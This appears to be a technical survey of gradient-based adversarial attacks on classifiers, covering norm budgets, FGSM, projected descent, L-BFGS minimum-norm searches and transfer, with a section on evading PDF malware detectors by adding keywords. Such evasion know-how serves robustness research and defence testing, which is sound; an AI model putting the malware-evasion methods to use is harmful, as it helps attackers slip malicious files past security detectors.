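# Adversarial Perturbations from Gradients: First-Order Methods Under Norm Constraints

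## Classifiers, gradients, norms and the two attack problems

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model's output wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a photograph of a pig that an image-recognition network labels an airliner after noise too faint to see is added. Random noise rarely has this effect, so an attacker has to search for the harmful changes.

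Most searches rely on the gradient, the list of rates at which a function rises as each of its inputs increases. Near a given input, a first-order method replaces the network with the linear function that has the same value and gradient at that input. It then solves the much easier linear problem under a limit on the size of the change to the input.

### Scores, margin and loss

A classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. The input x is a list of d numbers, which for an image are the brightness values of its pixels in each colour. The network turns x into K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x), also known as logits, and predicts the class with the highest score:

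k(x) = argmax_c f_c(x)

The predicted label is awkward to attack directly. It stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, therefore work with the scores, which for many classifiers are differentiable almost everywhere. They combine the scores into the margin, the score of the current class k minus the highest score of any other class:

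m(x) = f_k(x) − max_{c≠k} f_c(x)

Here k stays fixed at the class that the model predicts for the clean input. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

The other common target is the network's training loss. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j), and the cross-entropy loss is L(x) = −log p_y, where y is the correct label. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 and the margin is 1.

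An attacker can raise the loss or lower the margin, but the two are not interchangeable. Suppose a perturbation moves the scores to 2, 1.9 and 1.9. The loss more than doubles, to 1.03, but the first class's score is still the highest by 0.1, so the prediction doesn't change.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights. An attack does the reverse: the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The relevant gradient is therefore

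∇L(x) = (∂L/∂x₁, …, ∂L/∂x_d),

with one entry for each number in the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies weight gradients in training, also supplies this one. It applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers and, after one ordinary forward run of the network, delivers all d entries in a single backward pass. Nudging the inputs one at a time and re-running the network would take 3,072 extra runs for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels.

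For a perturbation η, the first-order Taylor approximation is

L(x+η) ≈ L(x) + ηᵀ∇L(x),

where ηᵀ∇L(x) multiplies each coordinate's change by its gradient entry and adds up the products. The same formula holds with the margin m in place of L. For a smooth function, the neglected terms are of order ‖η‖², the squared length of the perturbation. The largest of them is usually ½ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Terms with third and higher derivatives follow. Halving η halves the linear term and quarters the quadratic one, so the approximation improves as perturbations shrink.

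Many networks are not smooth in this sense. Their basic unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, which makes the scores piecewise linear in x. The linear approximation of the scores is exact within one piece, and the error comes from crossing into a neighbouring piece with a different gradient.

### Norms and dual norms

A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓp norm is

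‖η‖_p = (Σ_i |η_i|^p)^(1/p).

For η = (2, −1, 2), the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute changes, is 5. The ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length, is √(4+1+4) = 3. The ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any coordinate, is 2. Some papers also use "ℓ0", the number of coordinates that change (here 3), although it is not strictly a norm.

The choice of norm matters because each norm permits a different kind of change. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that an ℓ∞ limit caps the change in each pixel without restricting how many pixels change. An ℓ1 limit allows a large change to one pixel if the others don't change. Limits in different norms also have different scales. With 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of ε can have a Euclidean length of up to ε√3072, or about 55ε.

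How far can a linear function move under such a limit? Hölder's inequality gives the answer. For a gradient g,

|ηᵀg| ≤ ‖η‖_p ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The change in a linear function is at most the size of the step times the size of the gradient, provided that the step is measured in ℓp and the gradient in the dual norm, ℓq. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Some step always attains the bound, so ‖g‖_q is the largest change that a step with an ℓp norm of 1 can produce. If the gradient is (2, −1, 2), a step with an ℓ∞ norm of 1 can raise the function by up to 5, a step with an ℓ2 norm of 1 by up to 3, and a step with an ℓ1 norm of 1 by up to 2.

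### The two attack problems

An attacker of an image classifier usually wants a perturbation that changes the model's answer but not a person's. Balda and colleagues represent the person as a second, "oracle" classifier with its own scores, and they require the model's margin to become negative while the oracle's stays positive. Nobody has a formula for the oracle's scores, so they replace the condition on the oracle with a limit on the perturbation's norm, ‖η‖_p ≤ ε, where ε is called the budget.

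The two demands may still conflict. If m(x) is greater than ε‖∇m(x)‖_q, then by Hölder's inequality no perturbation within the budget can bring the linearised margin down to zero. An attacker can keep one demand as a hard constraint and pursue the other as far as possible, which leads to the two problems that recur throughout the literature:

- **(a) Fixed budget.** Do the most damage within the budget: maximise L(x+η) subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.
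- **(b) Minimum norm.** Find the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction: minimise ‖η‖_p subject to m(x+η) < 0.

The names follow *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient-based attacks. For images, both problems usually also require every pixel to stay within its valid range. If we linearise the problems and ignore that range, both have closed-form solutions. The solution to (a) with an ℓ∞ limit moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient. The solution to (b) is a step whose size is the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient.

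A solution to (a) stays within the budget but may leave the prediction unchanged, while a solution to (b) changes the prediction but may be large enough to see. *AttackBench* describes (b) as the more complex problem because the attack has to both find a valid adversarial example and shrink the perturbation.

Problem (b) also yields more information. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of inputs whose smallest harmful perturbation is larger than ε, for every ε, whereas an attack at one fixed budget gives only one point on that curve. The curves of two models can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved the ℓ2 budget away from the usual reference value, 17 defended models for one standard image set shifted by at least five places in the ranking. The curves are estimates, because the perturbation the solver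 finds for a real network may not be the smallest one that works.

### Access, goals and defences

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue for white-box testing on the security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box testing has become the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

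An attacker without access to the target's gradients can still use gradient methods by computing a perturbation on their own model and trying it on the target. If it fools the target too, the perturbation transfers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. An attack can combine the two. For example, Scionis and colleagues steer some searches towards a chosen class but count any misclassification as a success.

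Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that budget, because a better attack might succeed on inputs where this one failed.

Adversarial training, the main defence, trains a model on perturbed inputs that an attack generates against it as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

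min_θ E[ max_{‖η‖_p ≤ ε} L(θ, x+η, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over the data. The inner maximisation is problem (a).

### The usual test sets and budgets

Most of the reported results in this field come from three image collections. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, such as cat, truck and ship, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs, which researchers typically resize before use. A photograph resized to 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers.

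Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers rescale this range to 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard for CIFAR-10, lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. Some papers write this budget as 8.

Ordinary networks fail well before that point. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, measured a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

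| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 91.67% | 74.39% |
| 1/255 | 39.15% | 68.33% |
| 2/255 | 6.46% | 62.14% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 49.59% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 28.40% |

The defence lowered this network's accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Larger networks and more training data raise robust accuracy considerably. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, using 300 million synthetic training images.

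### A norm limit is only a proxy for human perception

The budget is a proxy for the condition that a person would not notice the change, or at least would not see a different object. It is a poor proxy because some changes within the budget fail this condition, and some that exceed the budget meet it.

Images that look alike can be far apart in Lp distance. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) give the example of slight rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 images, which changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in an image and at least one value by 0.87 on the 0-to-1 scale.

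Two images can also be close in norm and look different to people. Sharif and colleagues made two altered versions of MNIST digits, one with a standard attack and one edited by hand in a photo editor to mislead people as well as the network. Both changed less than 5% of the pixels on average. Participants read the attack's digits correctly 97% of the time and the hand-edited ones 3% of the time. In a similar test on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, participants' accuracy fell from 91% on clean images to 36% on images built to look dissimilar. That budget is about three times the standard 8/255, so the result does not by itself discredit the standard budget.

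Bartoldson and colleagues tested the standard budget of 8/255 more directly. Under attack at that budget, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629 images, and by the researchers' criterion 727 no longer fitted their original label. The researchers estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked set at about 90%, which would make a perfect score unattainable. The estimate is rough because all three people were members of the research team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect for a different defended model but gives no count.

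Studies disagree on how often people notice that an image has been altered. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people photographs of birds. Participants mostly missed perturbations at the smallest budgets, but spotted a majority at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of perturbed images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. The two studies used different images and attacks, and the choice of attack alone can greatly affect how visible a perturbation is. In a second test from the 2026 paper, every image had a budget of 16 and participants had to pick out the half that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

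*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested every value of p at once against human vision. Participants viewed a photograph of a cat in which 288 red values were all changed by the same amount, and they increased that amount until they could just see a difference. Any ℓp norm of such a perturbation depends only on the amount and the number of values changed, not on their location. Yet the median amount was 62 when the values were scattered at random and 37 when they were placed around the cat's eyes, a gap that no choice of p can account for.

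Better measures exist, but they are also proxies. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network, because nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and does not call the perturbations imperceptible at any of these budgets.

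Researchers still use norm limits largely because they are convenient. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that they are easy to implement and to study mathematically, and that some norms preserve an image's correct label better than others. Carlini and colleagues give a more principled reason. They concede that the norm-limited attacker is a highly limited model of real threats, but they consider it almost certain that a model that fails against this attacker will also fail against more realistic ones. Resisting norm-limited perturbations does not guarantee resistance to other attacks, since defences built for them have failed against the small rotations and shifts that Sharif and colleagues describe.

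## 2013: the first gradient searches for adversarial inputs

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first systematic attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed how to get past linear spam filters. Such a filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. A spammer can lower the total and keep the message readable by misspelling the words with the highest weights or adding a few that are typical of honest mail. These attacks took no gradient calculation, because the gradient of a linear function is its list of weights.

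In 2013 nonlinear classifiers looked safer than linear ones. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that year that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they suspected that the detector's complex transformation of its inputs was hard to invert. Biggio and Roli reject this explanation. They argue that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that an attack aimed at the nonlinear model would also fail. Such an attack can use the gradient of the detector's score to find which features to change, however complicated the score is.

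Two groups independently used gradients to search for adversarial inputs in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper that went online in 2017, wanted to test the security of malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would alter a prediction and expected it to visibly change the object or its background. Instead, the group found changes that people could hardly see.

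### Descent within a maximum distance

Biggio and colleagues consider a detector with a single score g(x), which is positive for inputs that the detector treats as malicious and negative for the rest. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance that suits the application. This is the fixed-budget problem (a), with d_max as the budget and a score to lower instead of a loss to raise. An attacker could stop as soon as the score turns negative, but a defender could then catch the file by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore push the score as low as the budget allows. Their algorithm repeats a short loop:

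1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is more than d_max away from x⁰, project it back onto the boundary of the allowed region.
4. Stop when a step no longer lowers the objective appreciably.

Biggio and Roli regard projected gradient descent (PGD), later a standard attack on deep networks, as an independent rediscovery of this procedure.

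The loop works for any model whose score has a computable gradient. For a linear model, g(x) = wᵀx + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so the attack moves in a straight line until it meets a constraint.

A support vector machine (SVM) scores an input by comparing it with stored training examples x_i:

g(x) = Σ_i α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b.

Here y_i is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a legitimate one, α_i is a learned weight, and the kernel k measures similarity. The popular RBF kernel is k(x, x_i) = exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), and its gradient is

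∇k(x, x_i) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)(x − x_i).

The third model is a neural network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units δ_k and its output g all pass through the sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives

∂g/∂x_i = g(1−g) Σ_k w_k δ_k(1−δ_k) v_ki,

where v_ki is the weight from input i to hidden unit k and w_k the weight from that unit to the output.

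### Flat regions and the density term

Both nonlinear gradients can shrink almost to zero. In the sigmoid network, the factor g(1−g) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when the output is 0.9999. The gradient available to the attacker therefore shrinks as the network becomes more confident that a file is malicious. The softmax outputs of deep networks can saturate in a similar way. Because g(1−g) multiplies every coordinate equally, it shortens the gradient but doesn't change its direction. The hidden units' factors δ_k(1−δ_k) differ from unit to unit, so they can also change the direction.

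The RBF kernel approaches zero as the distance between two inputs grows. With γ = 1, a stored example at distance 1 contributes a gradient of length 0.74 before weighting, and one at distance 3 contributes about a thousandth of that. Far from all the stored examples, the score is nearly flat and close to the constant b. Descent may move a malicious file away from the known malicious examples and into this flat region, where it evades detection only if b is negative. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps long, but steps in this region hardly lower the score, so the search ends.

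Biggio and colleagues saw a further problem with such regions. Training data there are scarce, so little constrains the classifier's behaviour, and an attacker working with a copy of the detector can't trust the copy's score. To draw the search towards legitimate examples, they changed the objective to

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_{i legitimate} k((x − x_i)/h).

The added sum estimates the density of legitimate examples around x, and h sets the distance over which each example contributes to the estimate. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours dense regions. Favouring them makes the path less direct, so the search often needs more changes to reach the same score.

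They illustrated the effect by altering an MNIST "3" so that a linear SVM would classify it as a "7". Without the density term, the altered image fooled the classifier but only weakly resembled a 7. With the term weighted at λ = 10, it looked like a mixture of the two digits. In a follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues warn that the term can also make the search miss successful evasions that lie outside the data, especially when the budget is small.

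### Evading a PDF malware detector

The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors represented each file as a list of about 100 keyword counts. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only increase the counts. The distance was the number of added keywords, which was capped at 50. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed.

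Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. The attack kept raising the count of the keyword with the most helpful weight, usually /Linearized. The RBF SVM was harder to evade, and the neural network seemed much more robust than either SVM. Biggio and colleagues attribute the network's apparent robustness to flat regions, where descent stopped after a few steps for most malicious files. Adding the density term made both the network and an RBF SVM with γ = 1 much easier to evade. The linear SVM, whose gradient never vanishes, became harder to evade because the term only diverted the search.

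Biggio and colleagues also computed the changes on a substitute detector, trained on just 100 files labelled with the real detector's answers. Without the density term, these changes worked on the real detector only slightly less often than changes computed on it directly.

All these attacks altered lists of counts, which can be difficult to turn back into working files. In one case in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, the same algorithm set a PDF's target size to −426,760 bytes.

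### How often descent fails on RBF SVMs

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured the failure systematically. They trained RBF SVMs to separate pairs of MNIST digits and varied γ, which controls how fast the kernel fades. An attack succeeded if it changed the prediction within 30 steps. These are the results for turning a "1" into a "2":

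| γ | Accuracy on clean digits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| 0.11 | 99.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

The attack's success rate falls sharply, while the classifier's accuracy barely changes. The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. Han and Rubinstein attribute this drop to a large γ, which leaves a gap between the stored examples of the two classes that is wide compared with the kernel's range. An input can become less similar to its own class without becoming more similar to the other, and then get stuck in the gap.

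Han and Rubinstein suggest that choosing γ well can protect a classifier against gradient descent. Their own second attack shows how narrow that protection is. With ten digit classes, descent on the top score f₁ may lower the runner-up f₂ too, leaving their order unchanged. They therefore descended on the quotient f₁/f₂, whose gradient is

∇(f₁/f₂) = (1/f₂) (∇f₁ − (f₁/f₂)∇f₂).

When both scores are positive and f₁ is larger, raising the runner-up's score has more effect than lowering f₁. On ten-class MNIST models with γ = 0.5, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The average change was about as large as in the few cases where plain descent had worked, so plain descent had usually failed even though adversarial examples existed at a similar distance.

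On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the quotient raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the runner-up's score was negative. It also doesn't apply to two-class models, where one score is the negative of the other, so the quotient is constant. The 1.5% in the table may therefore reflect a weak attack or a robust model, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

### The smallest perturbation of a deep network

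Szegedy and colleagues worked on the minimum-norm problem (b) with a chosen target class. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a wrong label l, they sought the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x+r) = l and x+r ∈ [0,1]^d,

where f(x) stands for the predicted label. Since the predicted label has no useful gradient, they replaced the label constraint with a penalty:

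minimise c|r| + loss(x+r, l) subject to x+r ∈ [0,1]^d.

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l, while a larger c penalises large perturbations more heavily. For each c, Szegedy and colleagues ran a version of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel within its range. L-BFGS is an optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. They then used a line search to look for the c that gave the smallest successful perturbation. They describe this as finding the minimum c, but since c multiplies the size of r, the smallest perturbation should come from the largest c that still produces the label l. The procedure would solve the original problem exactly if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so the result is only an approximation.

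It worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than 2 of a pixel's 255 steps. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)²/d). On MNIST they measured the average distortion that brought each model's accuracy on the training images down to 0%:

| Model | Error on clean test images | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
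|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.06 corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 1.7 for a 784-pixel image. Random noise had to be far larger to lower accuracy as much. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either sigmoid network. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%.

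The search was slow because every image required a series of full optimisations. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) later timed it on a laptop at more than 4 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. At 50 seconds each, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take almost six days.

The computation needed for the search also held back adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues did train one small MNIST network on a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples, and its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with a weight penalty alone.

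### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each model on the other models' adversarial examples. Examples made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time, and those made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time. Both networks classified every clean training image correctly, so the perturbations caused these errors. Some of the other rates are less informative. The linear model with the very strong penalty misclassified 21.1% of the 100-unit network's examples, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the clean images.

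For a stricter test, they trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Test images perturbed just enough to fool one network raised the other's error from 2.1% to only 5.9%. Scaling the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size gave an error of 2.7%.

A minimal perturbation moves an image just across one model's decision boundary, which may not be far enough to cross another model's. Biggio and Roli therefore argue that minimal perturbations are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but that security tests should use the strongest attack the budget allows, which also transfers better.

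### The "pockets" explanation

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They suggested that, like the rational numbers, these inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but dense enough that one lies near virtually every image. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they didn't know how common such inputs were.

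They also examined how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change. Their upper limits for the eight layers with weights range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. A small product would have ruled out small harmful perturbations, but a large one doesn't show that they exist, because a single perturbation may not reach the limit in every layer.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) recount in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that early speculation attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation. The 2013 results fitted this explanation poorly. A linear classifier with no hidden layers failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the sigmoid networks. Enlarged perturbations also fooled a network trained on entirely different images, which would be surprising if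 each network had its own scattered pockets of adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour, and used this explanation to derive an attack that needs only one gradient.

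## 2014–2015: the best single step under a norm limit

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore a perturbation whose entries are all smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because 8-bit image files can't record differences that small. They showed that a linear classifier may be unable to ignore it, because tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in its score.

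### Many small changes to a linear score

A perturbation η changes the linear score wᵀx by wᵀη. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the largest increase comes from moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This step is η = ε·sign(w), and it raises the score by

ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁.

If the weights have an average absolute value of a, the increase for d inputs is εad, which grows in proportion to d when ε and a are fixed. The growth is slower if the weights shrink as inputs are added. For example, if ‖w‖₂ is held at 1 and the weights are equal, each weight is 1/√d and the increase is ε√d.

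Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each input independently rises or falls by ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the score is only ε‖w‖₂. For equal weights, the aligned step changes the score √d times as much as is typical for random signs, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. If every weight is 0.1 and ε is 0.25, the aligned step moves the score by 19.6 and random signs typically move it by 0.7. The advantage is smaller for unequal weights and disappears if only one weight is non-zero.

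*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) reports a similar gap on MNIST with softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. For their least regularised model, the smallest step along the loss gradient that caused an error had an average Euclidean length of 0.27. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has about the same length, 0.28, but raised the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points.

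### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Designers favour nearly linear components, such as ReLUs and maxout units, because they make networks easier to train. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Even sigmoid networks are usually tuned to stay in the middle of the sigmoid curve, where it is almost straight.

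The attack replaces the weights w with the gradient of the loss:

η = ε·sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It runs the network forwards once and backwards once, keeps only the signs of the gradient's entries, and moves each input by ε. To aim for a particular class t, the attacker computes the loss with t as the label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In the best-known demonstration, a step with ε = 0.007 made GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network, classify a panda as a gibbon. That ε corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

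The cross-entropy loss also determines which wrong class the step favours. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, expand its gradient as

∇L(x) = Σ_{c≠y} p_c ∇(f_c − f_y),

a sum over the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, the weights are 0.24 for the runner-up and 0.09 for the third class. The step therefore works mainly on the runner-up. Both weights shrink as the network grows more confident, which makes the gradient shorter. FGSM still takes a full-sized step, because it uses only the signs.

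### The best step for every norm

The sign step is the best one for an ℓ∞ limit. For a general ℓp limit and a gradient g, the linearised fixed-budget problem is to maximise ηᵀg subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε. Hölder's inequality caps the gain at ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove that one step always reaches this cap. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the proof goes as follows:

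1. Give each η_i the same sign as g_i, so that no product η_i g_i is negative.
2. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when |η_i|^p is proportional to |g_i|^q. Since q/p = q − 1, this makes |η_i| proportional to |g_i|^(q−1).
3. Scale the result so that its ℓp norm is ε.

The solution is

η = ε·sign(g) ⊙ |g|^(q−1) / ‖g‖_q^(q−1),

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The predicted gain is then ε Σ_i |g_i|^q / ‖g‖_q^(q−1), which simplifies to ε‖g‖_q. Balda and colleagues use the same formula with a minus sign to lower the margin instead of raising the loss. By 2026 the result had become textbook material, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes it as a standard proposition.

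The three usual norms are special cases:

- **p = ∞, q = 1.** The exponent q − 1 is zero, so only the signs remain. A coordinate with zero gradient has no first-order effect, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves it unchanged.
- **p = 2, q = 2.** The step is εg/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient itself.
- **p = 1, q = ∞.** The whole budget goes to the coordinate with the largest |g_i|. If several coordinates tie, any split among them is equally good.

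For g = (4, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the formula gives these steps, with p = 3 added as an intermediate case:

| Limit | Dual norm of g | Step η | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 |
| ℓ3 | 5.19 | (0.088, −0.062, 0.044) | 0.519 |
| ℓ2 | 4.58 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.458 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.4 |

The ℓ∞ step gains the most because an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows more change than the other limits. The step has a Euclidean length of 0.173. Shrinking it to 0.1 reduces its gain to 0.404, less than the ℓ2 step's 0.458.

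*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) found the same pattern in real networks, comparing the two steps on MNIST at a Euclidean length of 1.5. The sign step cut the accuracy of a small fully connected network from 97.7% to 28.7%, and the ℓ2 step cut it to 20.1%. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 80.8% with the sign step and to 51.9% with the ℓ2 step. Aiming at the nearest wrong class of the linearised network reduced accuracy further, to 7.4% for the fully connected network and 50.1% for LeNet, but it needed a separate gradient for each of the ten classes.

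The ℓ2 step preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which can make the perturbation easier to interpret. Lyu and colleagues magnified such perturbations tenfold for a sigmoid network trained on MNIST. They erased a corner of a 2 so that it resembled a 7, extended a 3 into an 8, and turned a 6 into something like a 5.

These simple solutions depend on linearising the loss. Balda and colleagues also studied models that output numbers instead of classes, such as a network that adds colour to greyscale photographs. If the attacker linearises only the network's outputs and measures their change by its squared length, the problem remains quadratic. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

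### Pixel ranges and single-pixel changes

The formula does not enforce the valid range of the inputs. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* writes the one-step problem with two limits, requiring that ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε and that every entry of x′ lie between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to take the step and then clip, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

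Under an ℓ∞ limit, clipping the perturbed input to the valid range still gives the best solution to the linearised problem, because the attacker can move each coordinate independently as far as the norm limit and the valid range allow. Suppose the first input in the worked example is 0.95 and the other two are 0.5. The first can then rise by only 0.05 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so the best possible gain falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

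Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, the coordinates share one budget, and clipping can leave part of it unused. In the same example, the ℓ1 step uses the whole budget of 0.1 on the first input. Clipping halves this change to 0.05, which gives a gain of 0.2. Using the remaining 0.05 on the second input would raise the gain to 0.3.

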